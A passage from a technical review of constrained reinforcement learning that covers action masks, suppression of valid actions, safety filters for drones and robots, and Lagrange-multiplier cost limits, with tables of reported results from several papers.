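Huang and Ontañón did not test a penalty-trained agent under a mask. Most of their penalised agents almost never selected a nonexistent unit, so masking those selections would rarely change their actions, and the return would probably stay near zero. The effect on agents trained with neither penalty nor mask is harder to predict. On the largest map, they selected a nonexistent unit about 198 times per episode, so a mask would change nearly every action they took. Their return would then depend on preferences among valid units that training had barely changed.

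### How training can suppress valid actions

Finding a reward early doesn't help much if training has made the necessary actions very unlikely. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when an action is invalid in most states but essential in a few. In its example, an agent must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. Descending is invalid in the corridor, so each time the agent tries it there, training lowers the network's score for descending. Because the network shares parameters across states, the score also falls at the staircase, before the agent has reached it.

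Their analysis covers networks whose last layer computes the score of action $a$ as $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that the network computes from the state, and $w_a$ is a list of weights for the action. If $a$ is invalid in every state visited so far, one update changes its score in a new state $s^*$ by

$$\Delta z_a(s^*) = -\eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big],$$

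where $\eta$ is the step size, $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, which must be negative, and the average runs over visited states. When the staircase has features similar to those of the corridor, the product is positive and the score falls.

Let $K_T$ be the total fall after $T$ updates. If all $n$ actions start with equal probability, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

The proof relies on the changes to all the scores in a state adding up to zero. As some scores fall, others rise, so the softmax denominator can't drop below its starting value.

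The theorem requires the invalid action to be worse than the best valid action in every visited state, and the features of the new state to overlap with a weighted average of the visited states' features. The first condition is too weak, because the proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. An invalid action can be worse than the best valid action and still better than the policy's average, in which case training raises its score. For example, an agent that mostly takes harmful valid actions would learn to prefer an invalid action that does nothing. The bound holds if the invalid action is worse than the policy's average, which a large enough penalty ensures.

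The bound is exponential in $K_T$, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps. Every addition to $K_T$ contains the factor $\pi(a \mid s)$, so as the agent tries the action less often, the push against it weakens and the decline slows.

Many algorithms give the agent a small bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. The theorem includes a lower bound on these probabilities for that case, but the bound offers little protection. With a bonus weight of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the guaranteed minimum probability is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

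In experiments, the suppression was temporary. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions in which an agent can descend only at certain ladders. Without a mask, the probability of descending where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and remained below 0.01 for more than 100 million. It recovered once the agent reached those places often enough to relearn the action's value. With a mask from the start, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. After a billion frames, the best of the three network designs achieved a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, so the suppression had mostly delayed learning, though a shorter run could have ended before the recovery.

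They also compared the network's features in states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't. The correlation was generally between 0.4 and 0.8, but fell to about 0.3 for descending in unmasked training. The positive values support the condition on features, but they don't show that the bound is close to the true probability, which the paper claims.

Invalid actions in Craftax wasted a step but carried no penalty, so suppression doesn't require one. A penalty makes an invalid action's advantage more negative, which should strengthen the suppression according to the formula above, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not test this by varying the penalty.

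### Why a later mask may not bring an action back

Adding a mask after this kind of training may not restore a suppressed action. This is an inference from the theorem, and the experiments do not test it, because they compare agents that had a mask from the start with agents that trained without one.

In a state with 10 actions and a cumulative suppression of 5, the bound is $e^{-5}/10$, or about 0.00067. If the mask leaves this action and two others whose probabilities are 0.30 and 0.05, rescaling divides by about 0.351 and raises the suppressed action's probability only to about 0.002. The agent would then try it roughly once in 500 visits, whereas a network with equal scores would choose it a third of the time under the same mask. The mask raises the action's probability to 1 only if it permits no other action. Further training could raise the probability, but slowly at first, because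 the update is proportional to that probability.

For Craftax and two other games, the returns listed for the unmasked agents are identical under the true mask and under predicted masks, in all nine combinations of game and network. The agents may have run without a mask both times, so these results may not be a direct test of a late mask.

### Teaching the network which actions are valid

Penalties teach an agent only indirectly which actions are allowed. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that a penalty mixes two different signals, because whether an action is permitted is fixed, while rewards vary by chance. An agent that sees only their sum has to infer from noisy totals whether an action is permitted, even though a single observation of the permission signal could have shown this.

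Zabounidis and colleagues propose a remedy called feasibility classification. They attach a small classifier for each action to the network's shared features and train it to predict whether the action is valid in the current state, using correct answers from the simulator. To make these predictions, the network has to develop features that distinguish a staircase from a corridor, which weakens the link that causes suppression. After training, the predictions can also serve as a mask when the true mask isn't available.

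They tried two ways of weighting the classifier's errors. Focal loss gives more weight to cases the classifier predicts poorly. The KL-balanced loss also gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour most, so a mistake about an action the agent would never take adds little to the loss. The table shows the returns of their best network in Craftax.

| Training | Return with true mask | Return with predicted mask |
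|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-balanced loss | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The correlation between features in valid and invalid states was about 0.4 with the KL-balanced loss and about 0.8 with the mask alone. The collapse to −0.9 is harder to interpret because a network trained with only a mask has no trained classifier, so the collapse could come from a useless predicted mask rather than from losing the true one. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept much more of their return when they lost their mask.

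A smaller comparison by Zabounidis and colleagues is more relevant to a project that starts with penalties. They trained one group of agents with the classifier but no mask. The classifier's predictions were 99% accurate, and under predicted masks these agents did as well as agents trained with both the classifier and the mask. Designers could therefore train the classifier during the penalty stage and use its predictions to mask actions when the constraints become hard. However, training the classifier didn't prevent suppression, as the probability of descending still fell below 0.001 and recovered only after about 125 to 150 million frames.

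The classifier also needs correct labels throughout training, and a project that has them could use a mask from the start. The classifier is mainly useful for agents that train in a simulator, where labels are easy to get, and then operate where labels are unavailable.

### A tutoring study with filters added afterwards

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) compare constraints added after training with constraints built into it. Their policies choose lessons for students and earn reward for engagement, which students can show without learning anything. In the "post-hoc" condition, the policy trains with no constraint or penalty, and a filter acts only during evaluation. This condition therefore tests hard enforcement added after training, but not after training with penalties. Another condition, called reward-shaped, subtracts penalties from the reward during training. Their method, MC-CPO,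 masks lessons whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered and uses Lagrange multipliers to limit three other costs, such as engagement without learning.

In Olukola and Rahimi's simplest test, the policy chooses between a "hack" action worth 1 and a progress action worth 0.6. After unconstrained training, it chose the hack 99.9% of the time. Adding the filter after training reduced its return to 0.0005, while MC-CPO, which trains within the constraint, earned 0.600. The researchers conclude that filtering afterwards is strictly worse than training within the constraint.

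The figure of 0.0005 suggests a different explanation, because it is about what the policy would earn if the filter deleted the hack and left progress at its old probability of roughly 0.001. A mask that rescales the remaining probabilities would raise progress to probability 1 and earn 0.6, the same as MC-CPO. The paper's general theorem has a similar gap. Its proof requires the filtered policy to give the useful action zero probability, but the theorem's condition lets a filter choose any feasible action, including the useful one.

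A longer test has five lessons in a chain and five steps per episode. The hack still gives a reward of 1 per step, and a lesson gives 0.6. MC-CPO, which has the constraint built in, again returned more than the filtered policy (3.538 against 2.941), but its entire lead came from the hack, which it still used 30% of the time. After discounting, 2.941 is the most that any policy can earn here without the hack.

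About 74% of the filtered policy's discounted steps brought engagement without any learning, compared with 53% for MC-CPO. Every available lesson gave a reward of 0.6 whether or not the student learned from it, so unconstrained training gave the policy no reason to prefer useful lessons. Blocking the hack did not create that preference, much as a mask does not improve the weak policy's ranking of the permitted actions in the shortcut example.

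The tests with neural networks provide little evidence about late filters, because Olukola and Rahimi gave the unconstrained policy the same filter during evaluation. The two conditions therefore had to match, and both returned 34.64. The reward-shaped policy also returned 34.64, with the same spread across ten seeds and the same costs. In a larger version with 25 lessons, five penalty weights from 0.05 to 5 all gave exactly the same result as the unconstrained policy. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to a weak learning signal and report that the penalty was active. But even a slight change in reward usually alters a training run a little, so the identical results may mean that the penalty never affected training.

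MC-CPO changed behaviour in environments based on records from two real tutoring platforms, raising the simulated students' learning per episode by 18% and 54% and lowering engagement by 3% and 7%. It met all three cost limits in none of the ten runs on one platform and in two of ten on the other. Every unconstrained result reported for the platform with the larger gain matches the one from the purely simulated environment, and the paper doesn't explain why.

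One part of MC-CPO could help with suppressed actions. When a student's progress unlocks a new lesson, the method briefly adds a small chance of choosing it, in case the policy has given it too little probability. Removing this feature made almost no difference to the results. But these policies had trained with a mask from the start, so training had not suppressed the blocked lessons in the way Zabounidis and colleagues describe.

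## Correcting a policy's actions with a safety filter

A mask needs a list of actions to exclude. When an action can take any value in a range, such as a drone's thrust or a car's speed, a safety filter checks each proposed action before the system carries it out and corrects any that are unsafe. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters either replace an unsafe action outright or adjust it to a safe one by solving an optimisation problem.

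A common check uses a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter that picks the action closest to the proposal for which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the system may approach the edge. Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second when it is two metres from the wall, but at only 0.5 when it is half a metre away. If the policy proposes 1.2 at half a metre, the filter reduces it to 0.5. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so the robot never hits the wall.

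Other filters plan further ahead. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use one that plans 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, of a simulated drone's flight. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed action, stays within the limits and ends in a state from which a backup controller can keep the drone safe. The drone executes only the first action, and the filter then plans again.

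Oh and colleagues use a filter with a fallback policy for a simulated car. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious policy. If the car stops safely within those steps, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over for that step.

### How small corrections add up

Suppose an agent earns reward equal to its speed $v$, the speed limit is 1.0 metres a second, and the training penalty is $5(v-1)^2$ for any speed above the limit. Its best speed is 1.1, because a quadratic penalty is almost flat just above the limit. A filter added after training reduces each proposed speed of 1.1 to 1.0, which looks like a minor correction.

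But if the agent plans to cover 55 metres by travelling at 1.1 metres a second for 50 seconds, with the filter it will cover only 50 metres in that time. If a door at 55 metres closes after 52 seconds, the unfiltered agent gets through with 2 seconds to spare and the filtered agent arrives 3 seconds late.

An agent that observes its position and the time could notice the delay and choose another route. It will do this well only if its training included being late, and an agent that always travelled at 1.1 had no such experience. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same problem for robots that learn from demonstrations, where a filter takes the robot into states the demonstrations didn't cover. Its remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, since the states a robot reaches under a filter depend on the policy, the filter and the environment, and demonstrations generally can't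 match them exactly.

The mismatch can also make control jerky. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe "chattering", in which a controller keeps pushing the system against a limit, the filter keeps stopping it, and the system oscillates.

### Three ways to combine training with a filter

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between adding a filter only at deployment, training with it active, and training the policy to propose safe actions itself. One way to do the last is to subtract a penalty for each correction. In the speed example, these lead to different proposals:

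| Training | Objective when $v > 1$ | Best proposal | Speed with filter | Speed without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, filter added later | $v - 5(v-1)^2$ | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter active | $1$ | Any speed from 1.0 up | 1.0 | Any speed from 1.0 up |
| Filter active, corrections penalised | $1 - k(v-1)^2$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the filter is active, proposals of 1.0 and 3.0 produce the same speed and the same reward, so training does not favour the lawful one. A correction penalty makes the lawful proposal score higher. In theory any weight $k$ above zero is enough, because the agent no longer gains anything by trying to exceed the limit. In the first row, exceeding the limit does increase speed, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain.

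A small $k$ can still fail in practice. The push towards the limit is $2k(v-1)$, which is weak when $k$ is small and shrinks as the proposal $v$ approaches 1.0, so training may end with proposals that still need correcting.

### A drone with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested these arrangements on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. It had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds and earned up to 1 point per step for staying near the path, for a maximum return of 250. The rules limited its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure-eight, so following the path perfectly would break them.

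All the policies learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. One group trained without a filter and lost a fixed amount of reward, the violation penalty, at each step that broke a rule. The other group trained with the filter active, started every episode in a state from which the filter could maintain safety, and received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The researchers trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting points. The returns below exclude all penalties.

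| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
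| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

(Jerkiness is the rate of change of the control inputs.)

In the first four rows, the filter was added after a penalty stage. It lowered the unpenalised policy's return by 21.9 points, and this loss shrank to 20.7, 11.9 and 7.7 points as the violation penalty rose. But the largest penalty also lowered the return without the filter, so the penalty of 0.1 gave the highest return with the filter. Training with the filter gave at most 3.8 points more than that, which is small compared with a standard deviation of about 14.

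Hamilton and colleagues also tested penalty-trained policies with and without a filter, but left the effect of penalty size to future work. These results partly fill that gap by covering several penalty weights, the switch to the filter and a test without enforcement. However, the policies were frozen at the switch, so they didn't train under the filter.

The lower half of the table shows how much a policy can depend on its filter. At correction weights of 0.1 and 1, the policies had the highest returns of all with the filter and nearly the lowest possible without it. At weights of 10 and 100, the average return was the same with or without the filter. But at 10, the standard deviation was 14 with the filter and 50 without it, so some unfiltered flights probably still went badly.

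A policy can break the constraints even if its return is unchanged. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests, no version violated the constraints with the filter, but every version did once it was removed. Larger penalties of either kind led to fewer violations. The researchers conclude that the filter should stay in place even when training penalises corrections. They measured jerkiness but not how often the filter intervened.

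A further experiment tested each change to training separately and in combination, with a correction weight of 1. Filtering the actions removed nearly all violations during training, safe starting states made learning faster, and all three changes together gave the highest return. Policies trained with both filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than with ordinary training. Each training step took about five times as long with all three changes, because the filter had to solve a planning problem.

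Finally, a real Crazyflie flew a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, using policies trained in simulation and with the filter active in flight. The maximum return was 375. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 263.5 over five flights, and one trained with only a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7. Training with the filter gave 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5 at correction weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. The penalty alone gave about nine-tenths of the largest improvement over the policy trained with neither.

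In this task, the penalty had also reduced violations during training from 48% of steps to 14%, whereas none of the penalties in the first task got them below 67%. This may be why the penalty was better preparation for the real flights, although the tasks differed in other ways. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute the small gap to the simpler task and the caution of the penalised policy.

### Why a filter-trained policy can fail without the filter

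*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports the largest loss of safety. The researchers trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a filter prevented collisions. They trained one set of policies with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each action and the policy learns to favour actions with high estimates. When they removed the filter, 98.3% of episodes with these policies included a collision. All the robots still reached their goals, so they had learned the task but not how to avoid each other and the obstacles.

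Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. First, many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action, as in the speed example, so the critic can give a dangerous proposal the value of the safe action that replaced it. Second, the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of escaping one. The robots' reward included a term for collisions, but the policy can't learn much from it when the filter prevents collisions.

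The first problem depends on which action the training algorithm records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic assigns outcomes to actions that never took place. Some algorithms can't do this. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that PPO, for example, has to record the action the policy proposed, because it learns from the policy's own choices.

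Gadipudi and colleagues tried an algorithm that learns only from executed actions, and collisions without the filter fell from 98.3% of episodes to 8.0%. But when they ran the same policies in teams of 16, every episode included a collision, probably because the crowded arena produced close encounters that training had never covered.

Their remedy, which they call distillation, is to generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide and train the policy to imitate the filter's output in each one. With distillation, the teams of three had no collisions in 300 episodes run without the filter, whichever algorithm they used for the rest of the training. In teams of 16, between 2% and 13% of episodes still included a collision.

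They also prove that small errors need not accumulate, at least for robots that control their velocity directly. If an unfiltered policy breaks the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ by at most $\nu$ at every step, then $h$ never falls below $-\nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second and an error of 0.1 metres per second, a robot intrudes at most 0.1 metres into its safety margin, however long it runs. This is because the condition requires a robot inside the margin to back away, which offsets the error. The late agent in the speed example has no similar correction to bring it back on schedule. The bound helps only if the error stays small in the states the robot reaches on its own, which is why the artificial near-collisions matter.

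Penalising corrections gave mixed results in the same arena. Yang and colleagues train a policy with a filter and penalise it for corrections and for breaking the barrier condition. In their own tests, a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues combined this method with soft actor-critic. A single robot among four obstacles then collided in 2.7% of unfiltered episodes, but teams of three collided in 44.0%, and only 11.4% of those robots reached their goals. For the teams, the added penalties more than halved the collision rate of soft actor-critic alone but removed most of the robots' ability to reach their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that every route through a crowd approaches some constraint, so the penalties discourage every route.

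### What the optimality theorem covers

Dependence on a filter is compatible with excellent performance while the filter is present. Oh and colleagues prove that training under a perfect filter, one that leaves every safe action unchanged, need not lower the return that an agent can eventually achieve. Let $V^*_{\text{filtered}}(s)$ be the best achievable return from state $s$ when every proposal passes through the filter, and let $V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the best return of any policy that never fails. Their theorem states that

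$$V^*_{\text{filtered}}(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

for every state from which permanent safety is possible. It follows that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return, as long as it runs through the same filter.

The proof relies on the fact that a perfect filter turns every proposed action into a safe one, while the agent can still take any safe action by proposing it. The filtered agent therefore chooses from the same set of actions as an agent that may only act safely.

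The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts in a state from which permanent safety is possible. It also assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind will converge with the filter in place, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.

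It requires the policy to be nearly optimal already in the filtered environment, so it doesn't cover a filter that designers add to a finished policy. A policy trained in a different environment may not be nearly optimal in the filtered one. In the shortcut example, a perfect filter could replace the shortcut with standing still, which is safe. An agent that had learned to take the shortcut would then earn 0, while one trained under this filter would learn that the shortcut earns nothing and take the detour for 6.

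A sufficiently penalised policy can satisfy the condition without being trained with the filter. If it always proposes safe actions and is the best policy that does so, a perfect filter by definition never changes its behaviour or lowers its return. A correction penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return either, because an agent can always propose the safe action directly. However, a large penalty can still interfere with learning, as when the drone's return fell to 202.4 at a correction weight of 100.

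Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two driving tasks with five seeds per method. One filter simulated the car coming to a stop, as described earlier, and the other used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. The first allowed no violations during training, while the second allowed some because its estimates were imperfect. Policies using either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of two methods without filters. The experiments didn't test adding a filter only after training, or removing the filter from policies trained with one.

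### Adding a filter in a competitive game

*Turning Safety into Competence* compares training with a safety filter to adding one afterwards, using a simulated touchdown game between four-legged robots. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In the symmetric version, both robots try to reach the opponent's line. In the asymmetric version, one attacks and the other defends. The main method trains policies with a learned filter active and no penalty for corrections. Four other methods train without the filter, and the researchers tested each with and without it. The table gives the percentage of games each method won against the others.

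| Training | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Adjusted penalty (Lagrange multiplier) | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| Cost limit | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Episode ends at violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Filter active in training | not tested | 76.5 | not tested | 77.5 |

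In the symmetric game, the late filter raised the share of games without a violation from 76% to 89% for the policies trained with a fixed penalty, close to the 90% of the filter-trained policies. It hardly changed their win rate. In the asymmetric game, the late filter lowered the win rate by 9.8 points for the policies trained with a fixed penalty, by 13.5 points for those with an adjusted penalty and by 22.1 points for those trained with early endings. The policies trained under a cost limit gained in both games.

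Here, a filter prevents some immediate losses from violations, but it also disrupts a strategy that the policy learned without it. The win rate measures only the net effect, and many of the averages vary by 5 to 13 points between seeds. Still, none of the filters added late came close to the results of training with the filter.

The researchers suggest the gap arises because the other policies keep proposing unsafe actions, while the filter-trained ones learn tactics that avoid needless overrides. This is plausible, but they don't report the number of overrides for either group. A filter-trained policy could still propose unsafe actions if the corrected actions win games.

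They also extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues to two-player games. If neither player can do better by changing its policy while both use perfect filters, then neither can do better with any other safe policy. The result assumes that the opponent also plays safely, but in the simulated tournament, policies trained with the filter also did well against unfiltered opponents.

### Do the corrections become rarer?

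Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, provide some direct evidence on this. In their simulation, a car slides sideways through a long bend. The policy proposes how sharply the car should turn, and the filter adjusts the proposal to keep the predicted path within 1.5 metres of the reference line. Compared with training without a filter, average heading error was 42% lower and average distance from the line was 26% lower.

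Zhou and colleagues compare the policy's proposed actions with the filtered actions in three episodes from different points in training. Early on, the filter changed the proposals heavily, but the car still drifted too far from the line, which ended the episode. Later, the proposals became smoother and the corrections smaller, even though the reward did not penalise corrections.

Part of the reason may be that the reward penalised the same distance from the line that the filter limited, so better driving meant fewer unsafe proposals. The filter also smoothed its output, and a steadier policy would need less smoothing whether or not it was safer. The random noise that the algorithm added to the policy's actions for exploration also shrank during training. Three episodes are too few to separate these effects.

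Zhou and colleagues suggest that, after enough training, the filter could be left out when computing time is short. They didn't test the car without it. Corrections that shrink while the filter is on are weak evidence for removing it, because the policy has had little practice in the states the filter kept it out of.

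## Continuing to train a penalised policy under a strict limit

Unlike a mask or a filter, a cost limit has no effect until training continues. That training starts with the policy, the estimates of future reward and cost, and the stored experience from the penalty stage. The old penalty weight can also be the initial value of the Lagrange multiplier that replaces it. Each of these four can be wrong for the new objective.

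### What the penalty stage leaves behind

A policy trained with too small a penalty may exceed the limit when training resumes, and one trained with too large a penalty may be needlessly cautious. Testing the policy will reveal either problem, but errors in the value estimates are harder to notice.

Many algorithms improve the policy by following a critic's value estimates. In a penalty stage, the critic usually learns a single number, reward minus weighted cost. With a penalty weight of 5, the shortcut from the earlier example has an estimate of $10 - 5 = 5$, the same as a permitted action worth 5. If the weight rises to 6, the shortcut's estimate should drop to 4 while the permitted action's stays at 5. The critic can't make this correction directly because its estimate doesn't separate reward from cost, so it has to learn again from experience whenever the weight changes.

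*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids the problem by using one critic for the reward and another for each constraint, so changing the multiplier doesn't change what any critic has to predict. A team that plans to switch to a strict limit could train separate critics from the start, even while its penalty weight is fixed.

A cost critic needs violations to learn from, and a mostly compliant policy produces very few. If the policy breaks the rule in one episode out of a thousand, 2,000 stored episodes will contain two violations on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. A critic that predicts zero cost for every action would be almost perfectly accurate on that data, but it could not tell the rule-breaking shortcut from the compliant detour.

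Cost critics can also fail without any switch. Training favours actions with low estimated costs, so it tends to exploit estimates that are too low. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a run in which an estimate that should have been between 0 and 100 drifted to about −800 and the return collapsed. The researchers fixed this by keeping the estimates from falling below zero.

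If the stored experience contains penalised rewards, the new algorithm will count each violation twice, once through the old penalty and again through the multiplier. Designers can remove the old penalty only if they also recorded the cost of each step. Stored experience can also distort the multiplier's updates because it reflects old behaviour. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that the multiplier overshot significantly when frequent updates used many samples from earlier versions of the policy.

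*Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) proves that, without further conditions, adapting inherited value estimates can be as hard as learning from scratch, even when the estimates are close to optimal. This is a worst-case result, so inherited estimates may still help in typical cases.

### Where the multiplier starts

The standard update for the multiplier $\lambda$ is

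$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(C - d)\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $C$ is the policy's measured cost and $d$ is the cost limit. Suppose the step size is 0.05, the policy exceeds its limit by 10 at every update, and only a multiplier of 4 will bring the cost down. Each update adds 0.5, so a multiplier that starts at 0 needs 8 updates and one that starts at the old penalty weight of 3 needs 2. (In practice, the excess would change as the policy responds.)

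The multiplier's starting value matters even more if the policy already complies. A multiplier that starts at 0 stays there while the cost is within the limit, so the agent trains on task reward alone. The multiplier can rise only after the policy breaks the limit, and by then training may have undone much of the avoidance. Starting at the old penalty weight keeps the penalty as strong as before while the algorithm adjusts the multiplier, provided rewards and costs keep the same scale.

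A multiplier that starts too high can take a long time to fall. Because the cost can't go below zero, each update can lower the multiplier by at most the step size times the limit, which is 1 for a step size of 0.05 and a limit of 20. With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, and every violation raises it unless it has reached a maximum set by the designer.

Researchers often start the multiplier at or near zero. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* uses 0 or 0.001 for its standard Lagrangian baseline. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also start at 0.001 in *RBGA*. Their optimiser moves the multiplier by roughly 0.001 per update, almost regardless of how far the policy exceeds the limit, so the multiplier would need about 1,000 updates to reach 1.

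The source of the cost figure also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) warns that if a biased cost critic both guides the policy and sets the multiplier, the bias harms both. Its method therefore updates the multiplier using the actual cost of each training episode.

Under the standard update, the multiplier tends to overshoot because it keeps rising until the cost is back within the limit, even if the multiplier is already high enough. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to its rate of change. In the example above, a term that adds 0.2 per unit of current excess would immediately raise the multiplier by 2. A multiplier starting at 0 would then reach 4 in four updates instead of eight,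 and the extra 2 would disappear along with the excess.

According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), directly calculating the best multiplier for the current policy doesn't help with this problem, because the multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost crosses the limit. The paper's method adds a quadratic term so that the multiplier changes gradually. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

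### When direct fine-tuning loses compliance

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, tested what happens when a policy and its critics carry over unchanged into training under a cost limit. Their first stage was offline pretraining, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data rather than from its own attempts, as it would in a penalty stage.

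They then trained each policy further using soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 20. Nothing filtered the actions, so the costs reflect the policies' unaltered behaviour. The table shows reward / cost, averaged over five random seeds. "Marvel" is their method for repairing the handover.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Direct, a fifth of the way | Direct, end | From scratch, end | Marvel, end |
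|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 55 / 0.0 | 177 / 18.5 | 242 / 10.9 | 604 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 346 / 22.1 | 132 / 23.0 | 315 / 5.6 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 73 / 71.1 | 142 / 24.1 | 115 / 12.7 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 391 / 16.9 | 294 / 7.2 | 548 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
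| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,074 / 28.8 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
| BallCircle, multiplier in pretraining | 394 / 19.0 | 175 / 101.9 | 440 / 100.0 | 242 / 10.9 | 552 / 15.2 |
| CarRun, multiplier in pretraining | 270 / 17.0 | 399 / 38.1 | 205 / 50.1 | 294 / 7.2 | 511 / 19.2 |

In six of the eight rows, the pretrained policy started within the limit. After direct fine-tuning, four of those six were over it, even though the new training penalised excess cost throughout. Agents trained from scratch finished over the limit in only one of the six tasks, although their costs were often high early on, such as 88.9 in BallCircle.

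The last two rows come closest to a penalty stage followed by a strict limit, because their pretraining subtracted a weighted cost. Both policies started just within the limit and finished above it, at 100.0 and 50.1. Learned compliance can therefore disappear even while a limit is in force, though it's unclear from this experiment whether the same would happen to a policy that had trained on its own experience.

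In the first BallCircle row, direct fine-tuning instead made the policy too cautious. Its cost dropped to zero and its reward fell by two-thirds. Chen, Wei and colleagues emphasise this failure, in which a policy stays far below the limit and makes little progress. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similarly slow progress in ordinary tasks, where the caution that stabilises offline training later discourages exploration.

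### The two mismatches and Marvel's repairs

Chen, Wei and colleagues first attribute the problem to the critics. Offline methods deliberately assign high costs to actions that aren't in the recordings, because the data can't correct a mistaken estimate. Most recorded actions have no cost. The critics therefore estimate low costs for familiar actions and high costs for unfamiliar ones, whatever their real cost.

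To measure the errors, they compared the critics' ranking of actions with the rewards and costs that followed in simulation. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means the exact reverse. For recorded states and actions in BallCircle, the correlation was −0.39 for reward and 0.17 for cost, so the reward critic tended to rank lower-reward actions above higher-reward ones.

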